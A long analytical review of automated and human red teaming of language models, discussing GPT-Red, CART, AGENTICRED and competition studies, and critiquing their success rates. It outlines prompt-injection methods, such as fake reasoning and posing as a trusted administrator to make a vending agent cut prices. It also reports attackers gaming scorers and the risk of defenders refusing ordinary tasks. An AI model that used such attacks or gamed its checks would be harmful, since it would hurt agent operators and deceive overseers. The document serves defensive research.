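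People who judged the replies found a smaller improvement, with the rate on the saved prompts falling from 17.2% to 8.0%, or by about 54%. Ordinary scoring error could explain most of the gap, even if the target hadn't learned to exploit the reward model that selected its training data. The same reward model flagged only about half as many replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as people did, and neither of those had been trained against it. It seems to have flagged too many replies from a badly behaved model and too few from well-behaved ones. Whatever the cause, the 84.7% shouldn't be quoted without the 54%.

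Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because too few attacks were succeeding to provide material for a fifth. They thought further progress would need other attack methods or human red teamers. As in Llama 2's human testing, the falling success rate alone can't show whether the target had become robust or the attacker could no longer find new kinds of attack.

They also tried a different kind of attack, which uses a mathematical search to find a string of odd text to add to a request. It drew the most harmful replies in the first round but stopped working as soon as the target had trained on it. That training did little to protect the target against attacks in ordinary language.

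In a later system, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker holds a conversation and earns a reward at every turn, so it can learn how to respond to a refusal. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as well as the attacker, on the grounds that fixed, generic criteria pull attackers away from the target's weaknesses. This may produce a better judge, but if the judge changes between rounds, the success rate no longer measures the same thing in each round.

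### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The largest published system of this kind is an attacking model that OpenAI keeps for internal use. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, calls existing approaches to red teaming a bottleneck because they don't scale. OpenAI says that exercises with people take a long time to design and run, which limits how quickly it can find new kinds of failure and update its safeguards to address them. It says these exercises also can't produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for training. A model trained on a small set of attacks can learn to resist those and stay vulnerable to others, as Redwood Research came to suspect of its story classifier.

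The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes how the attacker trained by self-play, in which attackers and defenders improve by competing with each other. Each turn of the game goes as follows.

1. The system picks a task, such as answering a question from web pages, and a defender to do it.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker may interfere, usually the result of one tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to upload private data.
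3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. When it is ready, it submits a final version.
4. Programs and judge models check that the final attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on with the task.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
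7. Training adjusts both models towards the behaviour that earned rewards.

The second half of the defender's reward matters because a defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could get a perfect score by refusing to open web pages. This would be an extreme form of the evasiveness Anthropic saw in its rejection sampling models.

The validity checks exist because a real attacker who controls one web page can't rewrite the user's request or change how the browser works. If the attacking model could do so, it would win easily and the defender would learn nothing useful. For jailbreaks, the system also rejects messages that no plausible user would write, and messages that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for something like a translation.

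Attackers still sometimes exploit the scorer. In one exercise, the defender was told never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the rule counted Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this. Training on too many such cases could make a defender worse, for example by teaching it not to answer in Chinese.

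In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the DeepMind attacker had with invisibility. The researchers therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single type of attack would beat them all. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the other eight, which suggests that the attacks exploited weaknesses specific to each defender.

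The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating early defenders, so learning to beat the latest defender hadn't made them forget old skills. The final training run started from GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, and used about as much computing power as the company's reinforcement learning for its recent commercial models.

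### What GPT-Red found

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that imitates this and can lead a model to treat the attacker's instructions as its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI says such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. An outside research group found the same weakness at about the same time, so criminals could presumably have found it too.

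GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent in real use, which set prices and ordered stock for a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red disguised its attack as a message from a trusted administrator, essentially the same method the shoe shop's first successful tester used.

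GPT-Red's advantage over an ordinary model showed mainly on difficult targets. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which had not been trained for red teaming, attack a coding agent in ten scenarios that neither had practised on. The goal in each scenario was to steal data. The two models made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. In scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, GPT-Red also succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more often than human red teamers had.

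### Whether GPT-5.6 became more robust

OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red on its previous few models. For GPT-5.6, it used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections and trained the model on them alongside ordinary tasks. The results depend heavily on the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections | One sixth as many failures as its best model four months earlier |
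| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios like those of Gray Swan's competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, tasks and subject areas kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks by people, saved from the same competition | None succeeded, after a correction to one grade |

A direct injection is a user message meant to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 attempts. This is an excellent result, but it applies only to an attacker that had helped to train the model.

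The fourth row shows an attempt to deal with this problem. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out of training one collection of tasks from each area and all of agentic coding. On these tests, the model failed at least 11% of the time. This is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers had picked attacks for their strength, and grading errors sometimes stop any model from scoring 100%. But the failure rate is still far higher than one in 2,000, and much of the test material still came from GPT-Red.

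The last row is useful because its attacks came from a different source, people. But they wrote those attacks against earlier models, and such attacks often fail on a stronger one. A harder test would use an attacker that OpenAI hadn't trained and that could adapt to GPT-5.6. UK AISI's testers met both conditions, and they kept finding universal jailbreaks before the release. Their findings are consistent with the injection results, because GPT-Red had been trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and attacks hidden in images. They show that GPT-5.6's gains from this training were concentrated in the kinds of attack GPT-Red had been trained on most.

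OpenAI relied partly on a separate automated search to find jailbreaks. According to the model's system card, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single GPU, and planned to continue while the model was in use.

OpenAI says it also checked whether the model had simply become evasive, using general measures of ability and tests for unnecessary refusals, and found that its normal capabilities were unaffected. This is plausible because the defender was rewarded for finishing its task, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives the refusal figures.

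Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train models against malicious inputs, according to Wallace and colleagues, who cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also list a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini among earlier studies that used automated attackers. They describe the attackers in these earlier studies as either untrained or trained on narrow goals.

### Letting each result choose the next test

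Most organisations can't train an attacker on GPT-Red's scale. A cheaper option is to leave every model unchanged and get better at choosing what to test. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft Research in *CART*. One model writes a test, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The system records the result and uses it to pick the next test.

It has to balance following up a known weakness against checking areas it has barely looked at. After testing each of 12 categories of risk once, the system mostly relies on a method called Thompson sampling. For a category with n tests and f failures so far, it draws a random number from this distribution:

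draw ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

It then tests the category with the highest draw. The more tests a category has had, the more closely its draws cluster around its observed failure rate. If 4 of 10 tests about invented facts have failed and the only test about leaking data has passed, the data-leak category would still get the higher draw about 36% of the time, because one test is weak evidence of the failure rate.

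In a run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing. The thirteenth exposed a weakness in which the model accepted a false statement and built on it. From then on, two thirds of the tests went to the two weakest categories. To keep the attacking model from endlessly rewording one successful test, the system shows it short descriptions of earlier tests and requires it to vary things such as the language, the setting or the role it plays.

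Zhang and colleagues started from 4,090 existing test cases and compared their adaptive method with sending those cases to the target unchanged. The adaptive method found a higher failure rate for every model with results for both. The difference was largest for agents, where the original cases exposed almost no failures. As with other red teaming, these rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

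The comparison also doesn't show why the method worked. The unchanged cases had no attacking model to rewrite them, so some of the gain, and perhaps most of it, may have come from Claude Opus 4.8 rewording old prompts. To isolate the effect of adapting to earlier results, a fairer control would have had Claude rewrite randomly chosen cases without seeing those results.

### How much depends on the attacker and the judge

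The same team's second experiment is probably more important for anyone who reads published success rates. The researchers tested a single target, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven attacking models and seven judges. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, depending on the pair.

The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings, because the attacker uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next. GPT-5.5 was by far the most effective attacker, averaging 57.8%, compared with 12.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination ran only once, so some of the differences are due to luck. Even so, a developer could make the same model look safe or dangerous by choosing a different attacker, so readers need to know which attacker was used to interpret a published rate.

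When the attacker was strong, the choice of judge mattered more than you would expect from the 5.6%. With GPT-5.5 attacking, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude judged and 77.0% when Gemini did. The two judges were scoring different conversations by then, so the gap isn't purely a difference in strictness.

To test the scoring separately, six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi had been attacker, target and judge. They agreed with its pass-or-fail verdict 98.9% of the time. Kimi had marked about 17.5% of its own replies as failures. If the reviewers marked a similar share, kappa would be about 0.96, well above the 0.55 that Anthropic's human reviewers reached. This is encouraging, but models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes. Automatic scorers can also be badly wrong. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* describes one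 that put the probability of toxicity at 0.9871 when a model said that cats can't be friends with humans.

Adaptive testing also limits how far extra computers can shorten a run. Each test depends on the previous result, so the tests must happen in order, and each takes at least three calls to a model. Developers can launch many runs at once, but those runs don't share results while they are under way.

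### Redesigning the attacker

In all the systems described so far, people designed the procedure that the attacking model follows. In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) gave that job to GPT-5. They showed it an archive of attacking systems with their success rates and had it write the code for new ones. In each generation, GPT-5 produced several candidates, and the researchers' pipeline tried them on a small set of harmful requests. The best candidate was then tested in full and added to the archive. Later generations could also look up which earlier attacks had failed.

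Within six generations, this produced a system that got Llama-2-7B to answer 96% of the requests in a standard benchmark, compared with 60% for an established method designed by people. Without further adjustment, the evolved systems also worked on commercial models that had not been used to evolve them, including GPT-5.1 (100% of requests), GPT-5.2 (88%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (48%). These are shares of requests, and the system can try each request many times.

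The search could have found ways to fool its judge instead of the target, so Yuan and colleagues had five people review 200 replies. They rejected about one in twelve of the replies that the judge had counted as successes, which is too few to explain the results. A second judge, which scores the usefulness of harmful answers from 0 to 1, gave Llama-2-7B's answers an average of only 0.58. So the system nearly always got some kind of answer, but many would have been of limited help to a criminal. Its success rate could be much lower under UK AISI's stricter standard.

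The redesigned attackers mostly recombined and refined ideas that people had already had. Over ten generations against Llama-2-7B, all ten new systems used attack templates and combined and altered earlier prompts, and eight used the same technique to discourage refusals. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5's training on published red-teaming research, whose ideas it kept reusing. The search also needed a good design to begin with. When the researchers removed the better of the two starting designs from the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation.

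## Human and automated testers compared and combined

A developer with a fixed testing budget must decide how to divide it between human testers and automated attackers. Several studies have compared the two on the same targets, but they disagree about which finds more failures. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they counted attackers and attempts.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

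Suppose one of the shoe shop's testers holds 40 conversations in an afternoon and gets an improper discount in two of them, while an automated attacker holds 4,000 conversations overnight and gets one in 20. The tester's success rate is ten times higher, at 5% compared with 0.5%, but the program found ten times as many failures. If the tester cost $200 and the program $50, each failure cost $100 for the tester to find and $2.50 for the program. But all 20 of the program's successes may have used the same trick, in which case the tester's two could be worth more to the shop.

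People also differ in skill far more than copies of a program do. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that an open competition attracts experts, beginners and people who spam the submission button, so the average contestant is a poor guide to what a good attacker can do. Counting the whole crowd as one attacker instead overstates what any one member can do. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them will succeed about 95% of the time.

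Even the success rate within a single competition can mislead. Nasr and colleagues had contestants attack AI agents with and without defences. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.8% of attempts worked without a defence, and 32.5% worked when a filter screened outside text for hidden instructions. A filter that removes suspicious text is very unlikely to have made attacks easier. But contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so anyone who found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, which may largely explain the higher rate.

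### People with and without automation

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found that people beat the automated attacks of the time. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence favouring automation. The study analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website with puzzles about attacking AI systems, across 30 challenges over 400 days. In a typical challenge, the user had to get a chatbot to reveal a secret and could either type messages into a web page or send them from a program.

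The researchers counted a success whenever a user eventually solved a challenge. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand. Only 347 of about 6,600 pairings of a user with a challenge (5.2%) involved automation.

The gap of 22 percentage points is large, but users chose for themselves whether to automate, and someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more about attacking chatbots. The researchers also had to infer afterwards who had used automation, partly from the number of messages. They first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so a user who quit after three messages counted against manual testing. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight, so the comparison partly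 reflects persistence.

The gap doesn't seem to come from users saving automation for easier challenges. The paper's results for each challenge imply that if the manual users had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as the users with automation, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. The advantage must come from automation itself or from the skill and persistence of the people who used it, and these data can't separate the two.

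Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise promising attacks and then use programs to try many variations. Their figures don't directly support this. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of challenges, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. Mixing may not have caused the lower success rate. Many of these users probably turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would leave the mixed group with more of the hard challenges.

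The paper also reports that successful manual users were often about 5.2 times faster, but this figure is doubtful. Its median times are 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight. It also gives a manual solving time for one challenge that, according to its own table, nobody solved by hand. Times were measured from a user's first message and included breaks, so for someone who began by hand and then wrote a program, they covered both stages. As the researchers acknowledge, few people would bother to automate a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so the quick solutions are nearly all manual.

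Two of the paper's examples show what each approach is good at. One automated session got data out of a protected database on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up on the idea. On a different challenge, a person reframed the request as a game and succeeded on the twelfth attempt.

All seven researchers worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops software for automated red teaming. The company benefits if readers conclude that automation is better. The finding may still be right, but this is a good reason for someone else to run an experiment that randomly assigns users to automated or manual work.

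### A crowd against an automated search

Nasr and colleagues, from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against fixed collections of old attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported failure rate of 2% but failed 96% of the time against the adapted attacks.

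The researchers attacked agents with an automated search in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts, another scored how promising the results were, and the system kept a varied archive of the best ones. The search could send up to 800 attacks per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence.

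| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried every scenario | Below 69% |

People broke about nine scenarios that the search did not, which is the best direct evidence that human testers can find failures an automated attacker misses. Individually, though, people and the search performed similarly. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best broke about two more than the search, and the other two broke fewer. These individual results are rough because the participants didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

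The crowd had an advantage because up to 500 people tried each scenario independently, while the search ran only once. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would probably have broken more scenarios. If a second run were as successful as the first, the two together could break at most about 90% of the scenarios, and fewer if they broke some of the same ones. Nasr and colleagues say the human participants used fewer queries, but this seems to count each person's queries separately. If 300 people sent 50 queries each, they would have sent 15,000 in total, compared with 800 for the search.

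People did well with less information about the system than the automated search had. When the defence was a filter, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell them that a defence might be present.

The researchers concluded from these results that developers can't yet rely entirely on automated methods. They want AI companies to keep running exercises with human testers and to give them details of every defence. They also suggest that anyone who invents a defence should spend some time trying to break it by hand, since the inventor often knows best where it is weak.

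### GPT-Red against human contestants

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a very different result for GPT-Red, an attacker trained by competing against defender models. OpenAI recreated scenarios from the Gray Swan prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, and had GPT-Red write its own attacks instead of using the contestants'. In the announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

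The two sides worked under different conditions. The table compares the competition's rules with GPT-Red's usual set-up, as described in the two papers.

| | Human contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation before the attack | All of it | Usually the latest user message and the material to alter |
| Goal | The exact harmful action | A stated harmful goal |
| Practice on the target | Repeated attempts, with replies visible | A limited number of queries |
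| Extra feedback | Judges' verdicts on submitted attacks | Sometimes the target's full run, its probability of writing each piece of text, and scores from judge models |
| Tools | A web page for entering attacks | A terminal for writing and running code |

Contestants could see more of the conversation, but GPT-Red had much better opportunities to practise. It trained against a series of OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, so it had plenty of practice on GPT-5.1's close relatives, if not on GPT-5.1 itself. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the platform gave each one a random name. Dziemian and colleagues also note that GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, and it drew the fewest attempts of any model.

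It's unclear what the 13% measures. The announcement calls it a share of scenarios, but the paper refers to average attack success rates. It is probably how often a typical human attack worked, because it can't be the share of scenarios that contestants broke between them. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the model they broke in the fewest scenarios, failed in 35% of them. If the 13% is the success rate of a typical attack, this comparison averaged over the crowd, whereas Nasr and colleagues treated the crowd as a single attacker. That difference alone would make people look much weaker in the comparison with GPT-Red than in the comparison with the search.

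If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, 13 attacks on a scenario would break it about 84% of the time, which matches GPT-Red's success rate. In practice, it would take more than 13 attacks to reach that rate, because people copy each other and some scenarios are harder than others. GPT-Red's typical attack was still far better than a typical contestant's, but a large crowd might have broken as many scenarios.

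OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training in red teaming. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target. It did considerably better once it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from abilities and access that any strong general model could have, and part from its training.

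Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red teamers, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. This limit is important because the competition's organisers had already chosen the agent, the user's task, the place where an attacker could interfere and the harm to aim for. The result shows that GPT-Red was very good at completing an attack that somebody had specified, which is only part of a red teamer's job.

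### Dividing the work

The usual proposal is that people define the harms, look for new kinds of failure and check doubtful judgements, while machines vary the attacks, repeat them and rerun them after every fix. The case for it depends on whether people and machines tend to miss different things. Suppose that failure kind i turns up in a share pᵢ of human conversations and a share qᵢ of automated ones. After n human and m automated conversations:

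expected kinds found = Σ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ(1 − qᵢ)ᵐ)

In a hypothetical model with 40 kinds of failure, an automated attacker triggers each of 30 kinds once in 10,000 conversations but never triggers the other ten, perhaps because nobody gave it a goal that would lead there. After 100,000 conversations it will almost certainly have found all 30. Another 100,000 would add nothing, while 1,000 conversations by human testers who trigger each kind once in 1,000 would find about six of the remaining ten. If the automated attacker could trigger those ten even occasionally, more computing time might be a cheaper way to find them. The value of adding human testers to a large automated programme therefore depends on how many kinds of failure the automated attacker has almost no chance of finding.

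Developers often have people look for failures first and then have a model generate variations on what they found, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. This saves scarce experts' time, because a virologist needs to discover a dangerous line of questioning only once. But the resulting tests miss the kinds of failure that the experts overlooked. None of the shoe shop's hundreds of variants on a false discount claim included the request for a refund.

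Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to defence in *Rapid Response* (2024). When developers see a new jailbreak, a model generates many similar examples from it, and the developers use them to adapt their safeguards. This could make adaptation much faster, because nobody has to collect hundreds of examples by hand. It doesn't speed up the discovery of the first example, which still has to come from a red teamer, an automated attacker or a real attack. How well it works also depends on how varied the generated examples are. If they differ only in wording, the new safeguard may stop those messages but miss the next attacker's version of the same jailbreak.

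People and machines can also work together on a single attack. The best controlled evidence that this helps is that Ziegler's contractors broke the story classifier much faster with a tool that suggested changes. Newer automated attackers can follow much broader direction. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red highly controllable when given a few examples or general guidance about strategy, so an expert could describe a hunch and leave the model to work out the details. OpenAI's published tests don't measure how much such guidance improves the results.

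### From weeks to hours

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, go further and hand most of the process to a software agent. All three work for Dreadnode, the company behind the Crucible study. A person describes in ordinary language what to test, and the agent chooses from more than 45 types of attack and 450 ways to alter a message. It then runs the attacks, scores the replies and writes a report. According to the paper, this cuts red teaming from weeks to hours.

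The figure in hours comes from one case study, in which the agent tested Llama Scout, a Meta model, on 68 harmful goals with three types of attack. The agent completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours from the first instruction to the finished findings, without anyone writing code.

The figure of weeks comes from the researchers' description of how people normally work when they have to assemble attacks from software libraries. They didn't have a second team do the same assessment by hand, so the paper doesn't measure how much time the agent saves. They acknowledge that they never compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and they say that a full assessment would take days instead of hours. The claimed saving is believable for setting up and running known attacks, since much of that work is programming, which AI agents now do quickly.

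The study also didn't time any repairs. In the hypothetical 20-day round, cutting the attack time to three hours would save about five days and leave the other 15.

The paper's judging of its attacks most needs checking. It reports an attack success rate of about 85%, but classes only 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, or 62% in total. The 85% matches the total number of findings, 573, which is 152 more than the number of full and partial jailbreaks. The system rated the same number of findings, 152, as low severity, so the reported rate apparently includes replies that the system itself had classed as refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them.

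Dheekonda and colleagues recognise that automated judges can invent problems or overstate their severity, and their software lets a person reclassify any finding. But a faster attacker mostly shifts human work from writing attacks to reading results. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 573 findings, checking them all would take about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the test.

### Tasks that models have taken over

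The proposed division of labour already has machines write variations, and they now also do some of the planning that a person leading a red team used to do. When OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a coding agent in ten scenarios, GPT-Red chose which scenario to work on next and applied what it had learned from earlier attempts. It also writes small programs that try many versions of an attack at once.

Models can also suggest what to look for. In a post about red teaming with people and AI, OpenAI said that more capable models help brainstorm attackers' goals, judge whether attacks succeed and recognise whether they really differ from one another. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that accepts new goals in ordinary language, so users don't have to retrain it for each one. But somebody still has to choose the broad subject, and models that brainstorm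 harms will tend to list those people have already written about.

Judging is only partly automated. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft found that models agree very well on many verdicts, and programs can check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file. Harder cases still go to people. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the automatic checks sometimes failed, and human judges decided the appeals. The researchers also inspected every successful automated attack to make sure it hadn't just exploited a flaw in the scorer. One automated attacker had raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence.

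Replies on specialist subjects are even harder to judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used judge models and automatic detectors to score its attacks, and lists this as a limitation. It says that human evaluation would have been better, and that telling whether a reply is actually harmful takes specialised expertise when the goal is unlike those in training. A developer who saves money by replacing human attackers may need to spend some of it on expert reviewers.

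### Who finds new kinds of attack

People most strongly defend using humans to discover new kinds of failure, but the evidence here is mixed. OpenAI reported in a post on red teaming with people and AI that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks from their search. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5's redesigned attacking systems also mostly recombined published ideas.

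More recent attackers may be better at this. In a later post about protecting its Atlas browser from prompt injection, OpenAI said its trained attacker could discover new and realistic attacks from start to finish. In OpenAI's best-known example, an early version of GPT-Red found an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning.

People had also found attacks of that general type. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attempts from late 2025 into 27 strategies. The most successful was fake reasoning, which contestants used nearly 14,000 times with a success rate of 4.3%. OpenAI doesn't say when GPT-Red discovered its attack, so it's hard to say who was first. It seems fair to credit GPT-Red with inventing the attack independently and making it much stronger, but the example doesn't show that a machine found something people had missed.

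An automated attacker can find a new strategy without finding a new kind of failure. If it finds a cleverer way to steal data, it has still found a case of data theft, which its designers told it to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* treats how designers prime a system to surface harms as one of the main ways to classify automated approaches. Their choice of method affects which failures the system can recognise.

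### What people still find

Some of the clearest problems found by human testers were ones nobody had written a scoring rule for, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices and the outdated software in Microsoft's video-processing product. A reward for harmful text would not have led an automated attacker to report either.

These cases show that people can notice problems nobody asked them to look for. They don't prove that current automated testers couldn't do the same, because nobody ran a comparably capable automated attacker on the same products at the time. A model told to review thousands of GPT-4o recordings and report anything strange might well have flagged a cloned voice. Most automated tests in the research literature instead reward an attacker for reaching a known goal.

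A more recent reason to keep expert testers is that UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 before its release, despite all of OpenAI's automated testing. This isn't a direct comparison of human and automated testers, though, because GPT-Red had concentrated on prompt injection and the government testers may have used automation too.

A developer who only reran old human attacks would have missed those jailbreaks, because GPT-5.6 resisted every attack saved from the Gray Swan competition. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red, which makes sense as long as the people are free to try attacks that the automated attacker doesn't.

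A better comparison would give human testers and an automated attacker the same unreleased model, access and number of days, without a list of scenarios to complete. The organisers would then group the findings into kinds and count how many kinds both sides had found. Suppose people found 30 kinds, the automated attacker found 50, and 20 appeared on both lists. The attacker would have missed a third of the kinds people found, and people would have missed 60% of the kinds it found. Companies that already use both could calculate these shares from their own records, as long as they log whether a person or the attacker made each finding before turning it into automated tests.
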